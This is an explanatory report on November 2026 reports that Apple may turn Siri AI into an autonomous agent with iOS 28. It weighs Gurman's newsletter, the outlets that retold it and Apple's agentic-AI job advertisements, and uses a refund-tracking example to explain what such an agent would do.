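# The reported capabilities of Apple's planned Siri agent for iOS 28

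## Siri, AI agents and Apple's yearly software releases

On November 8, 2026, Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman wrote that Apple was exploring how to turn Siri, its voice assistant, into an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, chooses the steps toward it and carries them out with tools, without a new instruction for each step. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), a summary of Gurman's newsletter, Apple could begin this change as early as 2027. Seyfferth (2026), in *Apple prüft laut Bloomberg einen Siri-Agenten für iOS 28*, gave iOS 28 as the possible starting point. That version of the iPhone's operating system would come out in fall 2027 on Apple's usual schedule.

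Apple has not announced a Siri agent for iOS 28. As MacDailyNews noted, Apple has confirmed neither features nor a date. Its newsroom page has no Siri agent among its announcements for November 1 to 18. The planned agent has no public name.

### Assistants and agents

Unlike an assistant, which handles one request and then waits for the next, an agent retains a goal between requests. MacDailyNews suggests the planned agent could follow up on a refund. For example, a user might have returned a pair of shoes to an online shop that promised the money within ten days.

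A user would tell an agent once, "Make sure I get the refund for my shoes," and the agent would do the following up, whereas an assistant helps only when asked and leaves the following up to the user.

| Stage | What the user does with an assistant | What an agent would do unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the goal | Keeps the refund in mind, or sets a reminder | Stores the goal, the order number and the promised date |
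| Checking for a reply | Asks whether the shop has written | Looks through new mail from the shop |
| Choosing the next step | Decides to chase the shop and asks for a draft | Compares the date with the promise, then waits or prepares a message |
| Reporting back | Asks again, or looks at the bank statement | Tells the user that the money has come, or that the shop has refused |

The main difference is what triggers each step. An assistant acts when the user speaks or types. The refund is a standing task, a goal the agent keeps working on for hours or weeks after the conversation ends, so something other than the user, such as a timer or an incoming email, has to wake the software. Each time it wakes, the agent reads the stored goal, checks what has changed, chooses an action, carries it out and records the result. It also needs a way to tell when the task is finished. Otherwise it might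 keep writing to a shop that has already paid, or stop after a polite reply without getting the refund.

Ordinary phone software already covers parts of this. A reminder set for Friday appears without a prompt, but the user still has to do the work. An automation can search the mailbox every morning, but it follows steps the user set in advance. It cannot decide to respond differently to an offer of store credit than to silence.

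Some agents work only while the user waits. They might fill in the shop's return form, for example, and then stop. By June 2026 Apple's competitors were already selling agents that write code, search files and use apps, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). The November reports about Siri describe an agent that keeps working for longer. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027 [Gurman]*, wrote that a future Siri could keep pursuing tasks between conversations. The refund is such a task because it mostly involves waiting.

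### Siri AI

The planned agent would build on Siri AI, the rebuilt version of Siri, which uses large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language). Siri AI answers questions using the web, the user's messages, emails and photos, and whatever is on the screen. It also acts inside apps when asked, for example by drafting an email or adding a recipe to Notes.

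When Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on June 8, one of its examples was finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Finding the shop's message about the shoes is a similar request, so Siri AI can do the first stage of the refund if the user asks.

Apple released Siri AI to the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026 (Apple, 2026). Apple had said in June that the launch version would still be a beta, or test version, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the models behind Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

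Siri AI was at first available only in English. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish with iOS 27.2 on October 26, according to a company statement quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026). The same update let Siri AI recall past conversations, MacRumors reported. A user can now ask, for example, what Siri found out last week about a pair of shoes. Siri still recalls conversations only when asked, though, and MacDailyNews counts the current version among the assistants that respond and then wait.

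Many iPhone owners do not have Siri AI. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model, and Apple does not offer it in China, where the company is still working through regulatory requirements, or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, and states that regulators accepted none of its proposals. By late October, Apple said it was working with the EU on a way forward. An agent that depends on Siri AI would presumably be unavailable to the same users at launch, unless Apple expands access first.

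Siri AI runs partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests too large for the device. Apple designed these servers so that it cannot read the data, and it states that they do not store users' personal data and that outside experts can verify this. That is simple enough for single questions, but an agent that follows a refund for three weeks has to keep notes. If Apple keeps its promise, the notes would have to be stored outside those servers, perhaps on the phone or in iCloud, where the Siri app already syncs its conversation history. Cost may also be a constraint. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), some features, including image generation, have daily limits because they rely on powerful server models. A standing task that used such models at every check would incur the same expense.

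A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, apps and networks a running program can reach. For the refund, the agent needs access to the user's mail and perhaps the shop's website, but not the photo library. A permission model is the set of rules for what an agent may see or do and when it must ask the user. These rules would determine whether the agent may send the shop a reminder or must show the user the draft first, and whether it may accept store credit instead of money.

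### Apple's release cycle

Apple releases one major update a year for each of its operating systems. It previews the update at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) in June and releases the first beta to developers. A public beta, open to anyone, follows in July, and the finished version comes out in the fall, usually in September. iOS 27 followed this schedule, according to MacTrast's *Apple Announces Date for Public Release of Upcoming Software Updates* (2026). Apple announced iOS 26 on June 9, 2025 (PhoneArena, *iOS 27*) and released it on September 15 (Apple, 2025).

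Apple numbers each iOS version for the year after its release. It calls the software it released in September 2026 its "2027 releases", so iOS 28 is the version for fall 2027.

Apple releases smaller numbered updates between the yearly versions, each with its own round of betas. Christoffel (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* that Apple gave developers the first beta of iOS 27.2 on September 16, two days after iOS 27 came out. Apple released the finished update just under six weeks later. The third beta of the next update, iOS 27.3, went to developers on November 30 and to public testers a day later, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026).

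iOS 27.3 looks likely to arrive in December. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) predicts a release in the first half of the month. Apple has also promised Siri AI in Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year, and the iOS 27.3 betas include those four languages. The update lets Siri AI take more actions in Apple's own apps, but the reports about an agent concern iOS 28.

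| Stage | iOS 27 | iOS 28, if Apple keeps to its pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Preview and first developer beta | June 8, 2026 | June 2027 |
| Public beta | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| Release | September 14, 2026 | September 2027 |
| Numbered updates | iOS 27.2 on October 26, 2026; iOS 27.3 probably in December | From fall 2027 into 2028 |

On this calendar, Apple would have no reason to mention the planned agent before June 2027, even if the work were going perfectly, so its silence in late 2026 is only weak evidence against the reports. A feature planned for iOS 28 might also not arrive until 2028, because Apple could show it in June 2027 and hold it back for a numbered update the following year. The wait can be even longer. Apple first previewed the more personal Siri in June 2024, two years before Siri AI.

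### The people and the evidence

John Ternus became Apple's chief executive on September 1, 2026, when Tim Cook became executive chairman, as Apple had announced in April. Ternus had led hardware engineering since 2021 and had spent 25 years on product development at the company, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s CEO to Hand Reins to Deputy After Record-Setting Run* (2026). Craig Federighi, senior vice president of Software Engineering, spoke for Apple when it introduced Siri AI. Chawake (2026) wrote in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that Ternus has been pressing engineers to speed up the company's AI plans. According to Gurman, Federighi is one of the people Ternus has pressed.

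The third is Gurman himself, who writes the weekly newsletter *Power On* for Bloomberg. Most of what other outlets published about the planned agent repeats his newsletter of November 8. Levytam, Seyfferth, MacDailyNews and Schwarzenbach (2026), in *iOS 28*, all published within about a day of one another and relied on him, so they amount to one source. Some details also changed in the retelling. Seyfferth wrote that Apple is exploring the agent, while Schwarzenbach wrote that Apple is already working on it intensively. Schwarzenbach also wrote that the new Siri came to iPhones with iOS 27.2, though Apple had released it six weeks earlier with iOS 27.

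Reports from unnamed sources are the only direct view outsiders have of Apple's internal plans. They can show that people with access describe such a project, and roughly how far along those people think it is. Outsiders cannot check these reports, and Apple can change its plans after a reporter has described them accurately.

Apple's job advertisements are public and in the company's own words. They describe the kind of work Apple wants done and sometimes name the team, but companies also hire for projects they later drop.

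Software that Apple has released or given to testers is more reliable evidence because anyone with a suitable device can try it, and it gives a good idea of which parts of an agent already exist. Betas call for some caution because Apple can withdraw features from them. MacDailyNews reported that Apple tested a redesigned Health app during the iOS 27.2 cycle, pulled it, and brought it back in the iOS 27.3 betas.

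Other companies' agents, and researchers' tests of them, give an idea of how hard the job is. If the best agents often lose track of a task like the refund, Apple probably faces the same trouble, though its control over the iPhone's operating system might prevent some of the failures. The most useful evidence about the date is Apple's own record with Siri, because we can compare what the company or reporters covering it expected with what arrived.

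## What reporters were told about the planned agent in November 2026

Gurman's newsletter circulates second-hand, in passages that other outlets quoted or paraphrased. Several of these passages come from a MacRumors summary instead of the original.

The longest quotation appears in 凤凰网's *苹果AI计划曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based on that summary. Gurman begins with the rival agents Dots from OpenAI, Muse from Meta and Grok from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which keep track of a goal, work out the next step and carry on without an instruction for each one. He then says sources told him that Apple ultimately wants to go in this direction, and that he believes it could make Siri more like an agent as early as 2027. 송's *애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 ‘가속’ 압박* (2026), a Korean article, has the same passage and also separates what Gurman heard from what he believes, so his English text very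 probably did too.

The reported direction therefore comes from Gurman's sources, while the date is at least partly his own estimate. His November report is still firmer than what he wrote in June, because by November people had told him about Apple's aim. In June, MacRumors' *Apple Could Build an OpenClaw Competitor Eventually* (2026) reported that Gurman expected Apple to develop a system that could fully operate iPhone, iPad and Mac software. (OpenClaw is an agent that operates software on a user's behalf.) Public remarks by Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri engineering, had prompted that prediction.

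すまほん!!'s *ターナスCEO、Appleの遅れたAI開発の「加速」を要求。SiriがAIエージェントに進化へ！* (2026) reproduces one part of the account in Gurman's own English, his post on X. He writes that Apple "eyes autonomous, agentic Siri as early as next year" and describes the goal as an assistant that "can proactively manage tasks and get things done on your behalf".

### The four reported capabilities

**Operating apps and services.** Gurman reported on app control mainly as part of Siri AI in iOS 27. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden*, Gurman wrote that wider abilities in Apple's own apps could reach all users in December, with a preview of support for other companies' apps in spring 2027. Rechsteiner presents the agent as a further step. 송 likewise distinguishes the new app tools, which follow a user's requests, from giving Siri a continuing goal.

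Secondhand reports disagreed even about which apps would get this nearer feature in spring 2027. The title of AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) applies that date to Apple's own apps, whereas Rechsteiner and 송 apply it to other developers' apps.

The passages quoted from Gurman name no app or service that the agent would operate. Commentators made the connection to third-party apps. Schwarzenbach wrote that Apple has an excellent technical basis in App Intents, the framework through which an app declares actions and data that Siri and the system can use. Rechsteiner credits a similar argument to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. The inference is reasonable, since an agent that could not use apps would be little help with a refund.

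Gurman's words about tracking the user's goals describe Dots, Muse and Grok, and they apply to Siri only because Apple wants to go in the same direction. MacDailyNews, citing Gurman, wrote that Apple is exploring an assistant that can "remember what you want accomplished" and keep working toward it. This is a fair summary, but it omits that he was describing other companies' products. The retellings do not mention how long Siri would keep a goal or where it would store one.

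**Working out next steps.** The claim that Siri will do this has the same origin. MacDailyNews wrote that agentic systems in general "figure out the intermediate steps" and that Apple wants Siri to move that way. Schock (2026), in *Gerücht*, went slightly further. He defined an agent as software that determines the next step itself and said Siri is supposed to take exactly this direction. Gurman's phrase, which Schock quotes in English, is the looser "more like an agent". Siri would already fit that description if it planned four steps within a single request, carried them out and stopped.

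Gurman's own words "autonomous" and "proactively" in his post support the claim that the agent would carry out long tasks alone. The timing is less clear. Apple "ultimately" wants what Dots and Muse do, while the change possible in 2027 is a Siri that is *more* like an agent. The two statements fit a staged plan in which the first release might handle only part of a standing task. Seyfferth described a Siri that completes tasks independently, possibly from iOS 28, without separating these stages.

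As far as the retellings show, the best-known examples of long tasks did not come from Gurman. MacDailyNews listed tracking a refund, monitoring updates on a project and assembling a weekly summary, and introduced them with the words "could mean". These examples illustrate the idea, and nobody has reported that Apple is building or testing them. Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) also says, as part of its general explanation of agents, that an agent can work in the background and report back later.

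Schock also noted that the account has no information on privacy, permissions, specific functions or hardware requirements. Readers can't tell from it whether the agent would message a shop without asking first. According to 송, MacRumors added that even if the plan goes ahead, it is unknown how Apple would carry it out.

### Ternus, Federighi and the rivals

Gurman also described a private meeting in the weeks before November 8. According to 凤凰网, Ternus told Federighi that Apple needed to "accelerate" its software roadmap and quickly move beyond making only necessary improvements to Siri. すまほん!!, drawing on Gizmodo's version, adds that Ternus is frustrated because Apple's AI work lacks the urgency of its competitors.

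Federighi has a reputation as a sceptic about AI. 송 relays reports that he has worried about its effects on privacy, security and jobs, and that some employees think competing ideas struggle to gain support under him. 송 also credits him with producing a working Siri AI fairly soon after he took over Siri's development. Levytam (2026) wrote in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* that Rockwell, who is directly in charge of that engineering, is weighing his future. According to すまほん!!, Rockwell might leave his post or the company in 2027, in which case Amar Subramanya, who came from Google, and Sebastien Marineau could take over his work.

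In Gurman's account of that meeting, Ternus does not mention an agent. Several outlets made that connection themselves. Gizchina reported Gurman as saying that Apple wants Siri to become an agent, and then that Ternus pressed Federighi "on the point". Wallace (2026), in *Siri's agentic future*, described Ternus as pressing for a more agentic Siri AI, possibly in 2027, which combines his demand for speed with Gurman's estimate of the date. The connection is plausible, since an agent is the obvious way to go beyond improvements to Siri and Gurman put both items in one newsletter. However, Ternus could have said the same about other AI features, and no retelling describes him as setting a deadline.

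On November 2, at his first earnings call as chief executive, Ternus said that the design of Siri AI leaves room to add agent functions over time, according to 송, who credits the site iThinkDiff. Ternus also said he wants users to be aware of what they let an agent access. These remarks don't depend on unnamed sources, and they support the reports that Apple is moving toward an agent, though not the reported date. Federighi was more reserved in June, when he told reporters that it was "very early days" for "helpful long-horizon agent tasks", as Axios reported.

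In his post, Gurman names ChatGPT Dots, Meta Muse and Grok as the products Apple wants to rival. He also argued that consumers and the market leave Apple few other options, according to すまほん!!. That argument is his analysis of Apple's position and doesn't depend on whether a project exists.

Apple could also try to rival a product without copying its features. According to 송, 9to5Mac reported that Muse and Grok's agent each have a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which they work in the background. The accounts of Gurman's newsletter do not attribute such a design to Apple. MobileSyrup's *Apple pushing to get more agentic Siri ASAP* (2026) describes the company as racing to catch up with Muse and Grok, but readers can infer little from this about what Siri would eventually be able to do.

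### How the claims became firmer

As 송 points out, Gurman named iOS 28 as the next major software milestone, but nobody has confirmed that the agent belongs to it. The web address of Gurman's newsletter contains the words "apple explores turning siri ai into chatgpt dots like agent", followed by "ios 28 shake up". Many readers would connect the two subjects because they share a headline and iOS 28 is due in fall 2027. The shake-up appears to be a separate item about a change to the iOS 28 development schedule, though MacDailyNews reported a link between that change and Apple's AI work.

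Later articles tended to treat the project as established. On November 23, Chawake (2026) wrote in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* that an Apple agent "is in the works". A day later, Faisal (2026) referred in *Apple Rolls Out Siri AI Across Eight Apps* to the fully autonomous agent "Apple is building".

| Writer or outlet | Date | How firmly the agent is described |
|---|---|---|
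| Gurman, on X | November 8 | Apple "eyes" it, "as early as next year" |
| Seyfferth | November 8 | Apple is examining it, possibly for iOS 28 |
| Schock | November 8 | A rumour; 2027 is the earliest date, not a promise |
| MacDailyNews | November 9 | The headline has Siri finishing tasks "on its own in iOS 28"; the text calls the plans "exploratory" |
| Gizchina | November 9 | "Apple Plans" it in the headline; "a goal, not a product" in the text |
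| Schwarzenbach | November 9 | Apple is working on it at full speed, and iOS 28 is the expected release |
| Rechsteiner | November 10 | The form is open, and Apple might not pursue the plans |
| Chawake | November 23 | It "is in the works" |
| Faisal | November 24 | It "won't" arrive until late 2027 in the headline; it "may not" in the text |

Later reports were not consistently more confident than earlier ones. Schwarzenbach's, one of the most confident, appeared a day before Rechsteiner's, one of the most cautious, and both rely on the same newsletter. MacDailyNews and Gizchina each put a confident headline on a more tentative article, so people who saw only the headline in a news feed got the stronger claim.

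The biggest change in meaning is in the date. Gurman's "as early as next year" gives the earliest release he thinks possible, so it could still have been accurate in November 2026 even if Apple later released the agent in 2028 or dropped it. Schwarzenbach's "voraussichtlich mit iOS 28" (expected with iOS 28) is a forecast, and a 2028 release would normally count against it. Gizchina called Gurman's wording "soft" for this reason, although the same article's headline uses the word "plans".

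Faisal's article is the only one from late November that attributes a date to Gurman: the fully autonomous agent may not arrive before late 2027. This is compatible with the newsletter, but it narrows the earliest date from some time in 2027 to the last months of the year, when iOS 28 would normally come out. It may also reflect a difference between a more agent-like Siri and a fully autonomous one. The article warrants some caution because Faisal dates the arrival of Siri AI in Apple's apps to November 23, although Apple had released it to the public in September, when it could already act in apps.

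### Why the articles count as one source

Gurman has better access to Apple's plans than the outlets that repeat him, and Schock describes him as well connected, though not always right about schedules. Those outlets do not say how many people Gurman spoke to, or whether his sources write the software, manage the people who do, or heard about it from colleagues. This matters for an exploratory project because an engineer who has built a prototype and an executive who has seen a presentation might both truthfully tell a reporter that Apple is exploring an agent.

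Articles that only summarise Gurman's newsletter do not make its claims more likely to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a report like his is four times as likely to appear if Apple has such a project as if it does not. A reader who began at even odds should then put them at four to one in favour of the project. A second reporter with separate sources and equally good evidence would raise the odds to sixteen to one. But MacDailyNews would have summarised the newsletter whether Gurman's sources were right or wrong, so its article leaves the odds at four to one, as do the German, Korean, Chinese and Japanese versions. If his sources misunderstood something, all of these articles contain the same mistake.

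Retellings are still useful for recovering what Gurman wrote. The Chinese and Korean outlets each translated the passage themselves, so their agreement on his exact hedges is evidence of his wording, though not of Apple's plans.

Schock looked for a second independent source on November 8 and found none. No other newsroom appears to have confirmed the plan from its own sources by early December. The main new evidence came from Apple's job advertisements, which Pandey (2026) reported on November 20 in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*.

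## What Apple's job advertisements describe and what outside help it sought

In mid-November 2026, Apple advertised on its website for a "Senior Engineering Manager, Agentic AI – Proactive". Bloomberg reported on the vacancy on November 19, and The Straits Times republished the article, which includes long quotations from the advertisement, as *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026). In the advertisement, Apple describes an agent that can "use a computer the way a capable person does".

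### The November advertisement

Apple wants the agent to browse the web, work across apps, call services, run commands, and write and debug code, choosing the right tool for each step.

The agent could use some of these abilities to help with the refund for the shoes. It could open the shop's returns page in a browser and copy the order number from Mail into the form. It could also call the parcel company's tracking service to check whether the shoes have arrived. Calling a service means sending it a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or an action from another. This is usually quicker and more reliable than reading the same information off a web page.

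Commands and code can be useful in a consumer assistant even though few iPhone owners write programs, because an agent can write code as a step in another task. If a user asks how much money shops refunded last year, the agent might find sixty emails, write a short program to add up the amounts, and show the user only the total. The program would add them more reliably than a language model would.

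Apple also mentions "general-purpose computer-use agents". Computer use means operating software by reading the screen and tapping, clicking or typing. This lets an agent use programs that it can't access any other way. If the shop's app declares nothing through App Intents and its website has no API, the agent could still open the app, find the returns button and press it. The Straits Times notes that ChatGPT and Muse already control a Mac this way, and that Google's Gemini gained the ability on the day of Bloomberg's report.

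The agents should "coordinate specialized subagents along the way". A subagent is a specialised agent that handles part of a task for a main agent. For the refund, one subagent might search the mailbox while another reads the shop's returns policy, and the main agent would compare their findings. Each subagent would have less to read, and Apple could block the one that visits websites from accessing the mail. But the main agent would depend on their summaries. If the mail subagent reported that the shop had promised a refund but left out "minus return postage", the main agent would expect the wrong amount.

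Apple wrote that a team is already building the "foundation for that future" and that the new manager would "make it real". The passages Bloomberg quoted don't identify this team or the groups it would work with. The link to the vacancy in Six Colors' *Apple staffing up AI agent developers* (2026) contains "SFTWR", which presumably stands for Apple's software organisation, run by Federighi.

Apple soon took the advertisement down. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *Apples nächster Schritt?*, described it as deleted on November 20, a day after Bloomberg's report. Two days later, 男子ハック's *Apple、アプリ操作やウェブ閲覧、コーディングを自律実行するAIエージェントを開発中か* (2026) linked to the advertisement on Apple's jobs website and reported that the page no longer opened. Neither article gives a reason. Apple is unlikely to have filled a senior post within days. It may have disliked the attention or wanted to reword the text, and the removal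 does not show that it dropped the work.

The advertisement's content is fairly certain because enough people read it. In Engadget's *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent*, Washenko (2026) quotes the words "capable, reliable and safe", which do not appear in Bloomberg's article, so Washenko probably read Apple's text directly. MacDailyNews' *Apple posts job listings seeking engineers to develop autonomous AI agent* (2026) gives the full job title.

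According to 凤凰网's *AI Agent元年，苹果是最后一个入局的巨头* (2026), Apple asked applicants for a second vacancy to routinely use Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. AiSeek's *Apple plans an autonomous assistant to handle multistep tasks across apps* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weaker source, adds that the person hired would test Apple's agent and improve it with feedback. Requiring applicants to know rivals' tools does not mean that Apple's agent will run on rivals' models. In May, Apple had already advertised another engineering post that required a commitment to using AI tools in daily work.

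### The components in the August advertisement

Three months earlier, on August 4, Apple had advertised a related post, *Senior Engineering Manager, Agentic AI & Intelligent Reasoning* (2026). A full copy is on the job board of AnitaB.org, a non-profit for women in computing. The post is in Apple's AI, Search & Knowledge Platforms team, which builds the technology behind Siri, the Safari browser and the Spotlight search function. The manager would work with Apple's groups for foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind its AI features), retrieval, knowledge, ranking, search, personalisation and products.

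Most of the work concerns answering questions. Apple calls the product an "answer & knowledge platform" and wants it to handle multi-part requests, research topics in depth and base its answers on evidence. However, a system that researches difficult questions needs many of the same components as one that carries out tasks for a user, such as pursuing a refund.

Task decomposition comes first. When a user says, "Make sure I get the refund for my shoes," the agent splits the request into smaller jobs: find the order, work out when the refund is due, check whether it has arrived, and write to the shop if it hasn't.

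Planning means putting these jobs in order and attaching conditions to them. The agent should wait until the due date and look for the money before it complains. It also has to change the plan when circumstances change, for example by finding the proof of postage if the shop replies that the parcel never arrived. This is probably what Apple means by "adaptive execution", another item on its list.

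Retrieval finds the information that the plan requires, and one search is often not enough. Suppose the user posted the shoes on March 1:

1. The order confirmation contains the order number.
2. A search for that number turns up an email with the parcel's tracking code.
3. The tracking page shows that the shop received the shoes on March 4.
4. The returns policy on the shop's website allows ten days from receipt.

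The money is therefore due by March 14. Apple uses the term "multi-hop reasoning" for tasks like this, where the agent must combine facts from several places. An agent that stopped after the first email might count ten days from March 1 and complain three days early.

The agent then needs memory to keep the due date, the order number and a record of what it has done. Otherwise it would repeat the four searches each time it resumed, and it might write to the shop twice. Apple does not specify how long this memory should last. A research question may need it for only a few minutes, while the refund needs it for two weeks. The word "memory" in the advertisement is therefore weak evidence that Apple is building standing tasks.

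Tool use connects the language model to other software. The model only produces text, so to search the mailbox it writes a structured request that names the tool and gives details, such as the shop as sender and March 4 as the earliest date. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results to the model. Apple also wants experience with this for another vacancy, *Senior AI Software Engineer, App Intelligence*. Applicants should have designed such interfaces and validated a model's output. Validation could, for example, catch a request with an impossible date before it reaches the mail app.

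Suppose the shop writes on March 13 that it has issued the refund. Verification means checking whether the money has arrived and whether the amount is right. If the shoes cost $80 and the bank shows a refund of $74, the agent should look for a postage charge before it tells the user that the refund is correct. Apple lists verification next to evidence gathering, so it probably means checking answers. An agent that acts must also check its actions, such as whether its message to the shop was sent.

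Apple's engineers are responsible for evaluating the agent before and after release. They could build several hundred simulated mailboxes in which some shops pay on time, some pay late and some offer only store credit, and count how often the agent responds correctly. Apple asks for simulation environments, reasoning tests, and measures of planning accuracy and factual consistency. Separate measures are useful because one bad result can have several causes. If the agent complains too early, it may have missed an email or miscounted the days, and engineers would fix these faults in different places.

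Another piece of software, which Apple calls an orchestration platform, decides which component runs when. All of this could produce a better Siri that still stops after each answer. The August advertisement shows that Apple wanted these components for Siri and other products, but it does not mention operating apps through the screen or continuing a task after the conversation ends.

### Agent infrastructure on the device and on Apple's servers

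Apple advertised two other management posts with "Agentic Infrastructure" in the title. The first, Apple's *Software Engineering Manager* (2026), dates from May 15 and concerns Apple's operating systems. The word "agentic" appears only in the title. The text describes a group called Special Projects, which creates new ways for people to interact with generative AI "across a large variety of iOS apps and frameworks". Applicants need iOS development experience and deep knowledge of Apple's toolkits for its operating systems.

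This advertisement is the most closely connected to the iPhone. Apple posted it about three weeks before introducing Siri AI, and a manager who started that summer could have contributed little to a September release. The job was therefore more likely for later work, although the advertisement could equally well describe improvements to Siri AI or an autonomous agent.

Apple posted the second advertisement, *Senior Software Engineering Manager, Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), on July 12. The team writes the server software for Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features, and is building "the next generation of Private Cloud Compute inference and agentic services". Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The manager would oversee the design of the "core agentic architecture" and turn successful prototypes into systems that the rest of Apple can depend on.

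Servers would be useful for a task like the refund because they can work while the phone is off or low on battery. But the July text does not explain how an agent running on them would remember a due date two weeks away, given Apple's promise not to store personal data there. Apple also wants the manager to spread AI tools and "agentic workflows" among its own software engineers to make them more productive, so not every use of "agentic" is a sign of the planned Siri agent.

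| Posted in 2026 | Post | Main work | Siri in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Manager, Apple OS Agentic Infrastructure | Generative AI in iOS apps and frameworks | No |
| July 12 | Senior manager, Agentic Infrastructure | Agent services on Private Cloud Compute, and tools for developers | No |
| August 4 | Senior manager, Agentic AI & Intelligent Reasoning | Research and answers to complex questions | Yes |
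| Mid-November | Senior manager, Agentic AI – Proactive | Agents that operate a computer | Not in the quoted passages |

Apple has not described a plan linking the four advertised jobs. They could belong to one, with the May team working on the operating system, the July team on the servers, the August team on reasoning and the November team on the agent itself. But large companies often have several groups working on similar things without much coordination.

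### What the advertisements add to the press account

The table below compares the November advertisement with the accounts of Gurman's newsletter from earlier that month.

| Subject | Accounts of Gurman's newsletter | Apple's text, as quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Code and commands | Absent | The agent writes and debugs code and runs commands |
| Operating apps | Apple's wish to follow rivals that do this; no app named | Work across apps, and computer use |
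| Working out steps | A feature of rival agents that Apple wants to follow | Agents that plan and carry out multistep tasks |
| Keeping a goal for days or weeks | A feature of rival agents that Apple wants to follow | Absent, unless "proactive" implies it |
| Product name | Siri | Absent |
| Date | 2027 at the earliest | Absent |

Gurman's June prediction, as reported by MacRumors, already included control of the Mac. In November, Apple itself wrote about building agents that use a computer.

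The two accounts differ most on how long the agent works. The rival agents Gurman pointed to keep working without the user. In the quoted passages, Apple describes a wide range of actions but does not say how long its agent should continue. An agent that finished its work in four minutes while the user watched could match most of Apple's description and still be of little use for a refund that takes two weeks. The word "proactive" in the job title suggests an agent that acts without a prompt, but Apple could also use it for a suggestion shown at the right moment.

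Apple's choice of examples also points to the Mac more than to the iPhone. People use terminals, where they type commands, on a Mac, and the iPhone has no built-in terminal app. Schwarzenbach therefore reads the vacancy as a plan for an agent that operates the Mac at system level. Bloomberg reads it more broadly, as a plan for an agent that moves through the interfaces of Apple's operating systems in general. Alternatively, the user might give the instruction on an iPhone and the commands might run on Apple's servers, which would fit the July advertisement. If Schwarzenbach is right, the first version might arrive with the next macOS, and iOS 28 might get fewer of the agent's capabilities.

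Some details in the coverage come from journalists, not from the job advertisement. 凤凰网 illustrated the agent with its own example of a business trip to Tokyo, for which it would compare flights, choose hotels and arrange meetings around the user's calendar. Bloomberg reported that Apple has considered introducing the service "as soon as the end of next year" and that development is still at an early stage. Faisal's "late 2027", published five days later, may well come from this report. The end of 2027 is later than the usual September release, so it would fit a numbered update to iOS 28 better than the first version. MacDailyNews repeated the date and added that nobody had confirmed an official timeline. An Apple spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

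### How far job advertisements can be trusted

Apple wrote "We're building AI agents" in the present tense, which is good evidence that work has begun. The rest of the text describes what the agents should eventually do. Apple does not claim that a prototype can already choose between a browser and a terminal, though it would be unlikely to announce that in a job advertisement. Apple also has a reason to make the project sound ambitious, because it needs to attract applicants who could work for OpenAI or Anthropic instead.

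The job advertisement makes it nearly certain that Apple has an agent project, because Apple would be very unlikely to publish it otherwise. It gives little evidence of whether the agent will arrive with iOS 28, because Apple might advertise this post just as readily for a product due in 2029 as for one due in 2027.

If anything, the timing makes a complete agent in the first release of iOS 28 slightly less likely. The June preview would come about six and a half months after the vacancy appeared. If Apple took three months to fill the post, the new manager would have only a little over three months to shape the product before the preview. However, the existing team would have been working in the meantime, and Apple could still add features during the summer. The new manager might also be replacing someone, in which case the project could be further along than the advertisement suggests.

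Jason Snell of Six Colors saw the listing as further evidence that Apple is trying to speed up its work on built-in AI features. Meta's shares fell by nearly 2% and Anthropic's by more than 3% in late trading after Bloomberg's report. The drop shows that traders took Apple seriously as a competitor, but they knew no more about the product than the article's other readers.

### The claim that Apple was seeking support

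On November 20, mobiFlip's *Siri AI* (2026) reported in its German headline that Apple was seeking support for iOS 28. This support meant staff Apple wanted to hire, though the German word "Unterstützung" can also mean help from a partner company. Oliver Schwuchow, who wrote the article, cites the job advertisements reported by Bloomberg as evidence that Apple is looking for support for the Siri agent.

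Schwuchow also connects the vacancies to iOS 28 more firmly than the evidence allows. He writes that the agent is supposed to arrive the following autumn, but neither the quoted passages nor Bloomberg's article mentions iOS 28. He did not expect the agent to reach the European Union before 2028, and then only if Apple had finished it, because it was still unclear when Siri AI would launch there.

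None of the articles about the vacancies names an outside company that Apple has asked to help build the agent, though Apple did look for outside help with Siri AI.

### Outside help for Siri AI

Apple and Google announced a multiyear collaboration in a joint statement in January 2026, under which Apple bases its next generation of foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The companies did not publish a price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

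The joint statement covers future Apple Intelligence features as well as a more personal Siri. It does not mention an agent, but an agent released in 2027 could count as one of those features, and Apple would have reason to use the models it already pays for. The reports from November 2026 do not identify which model the agent would run on.

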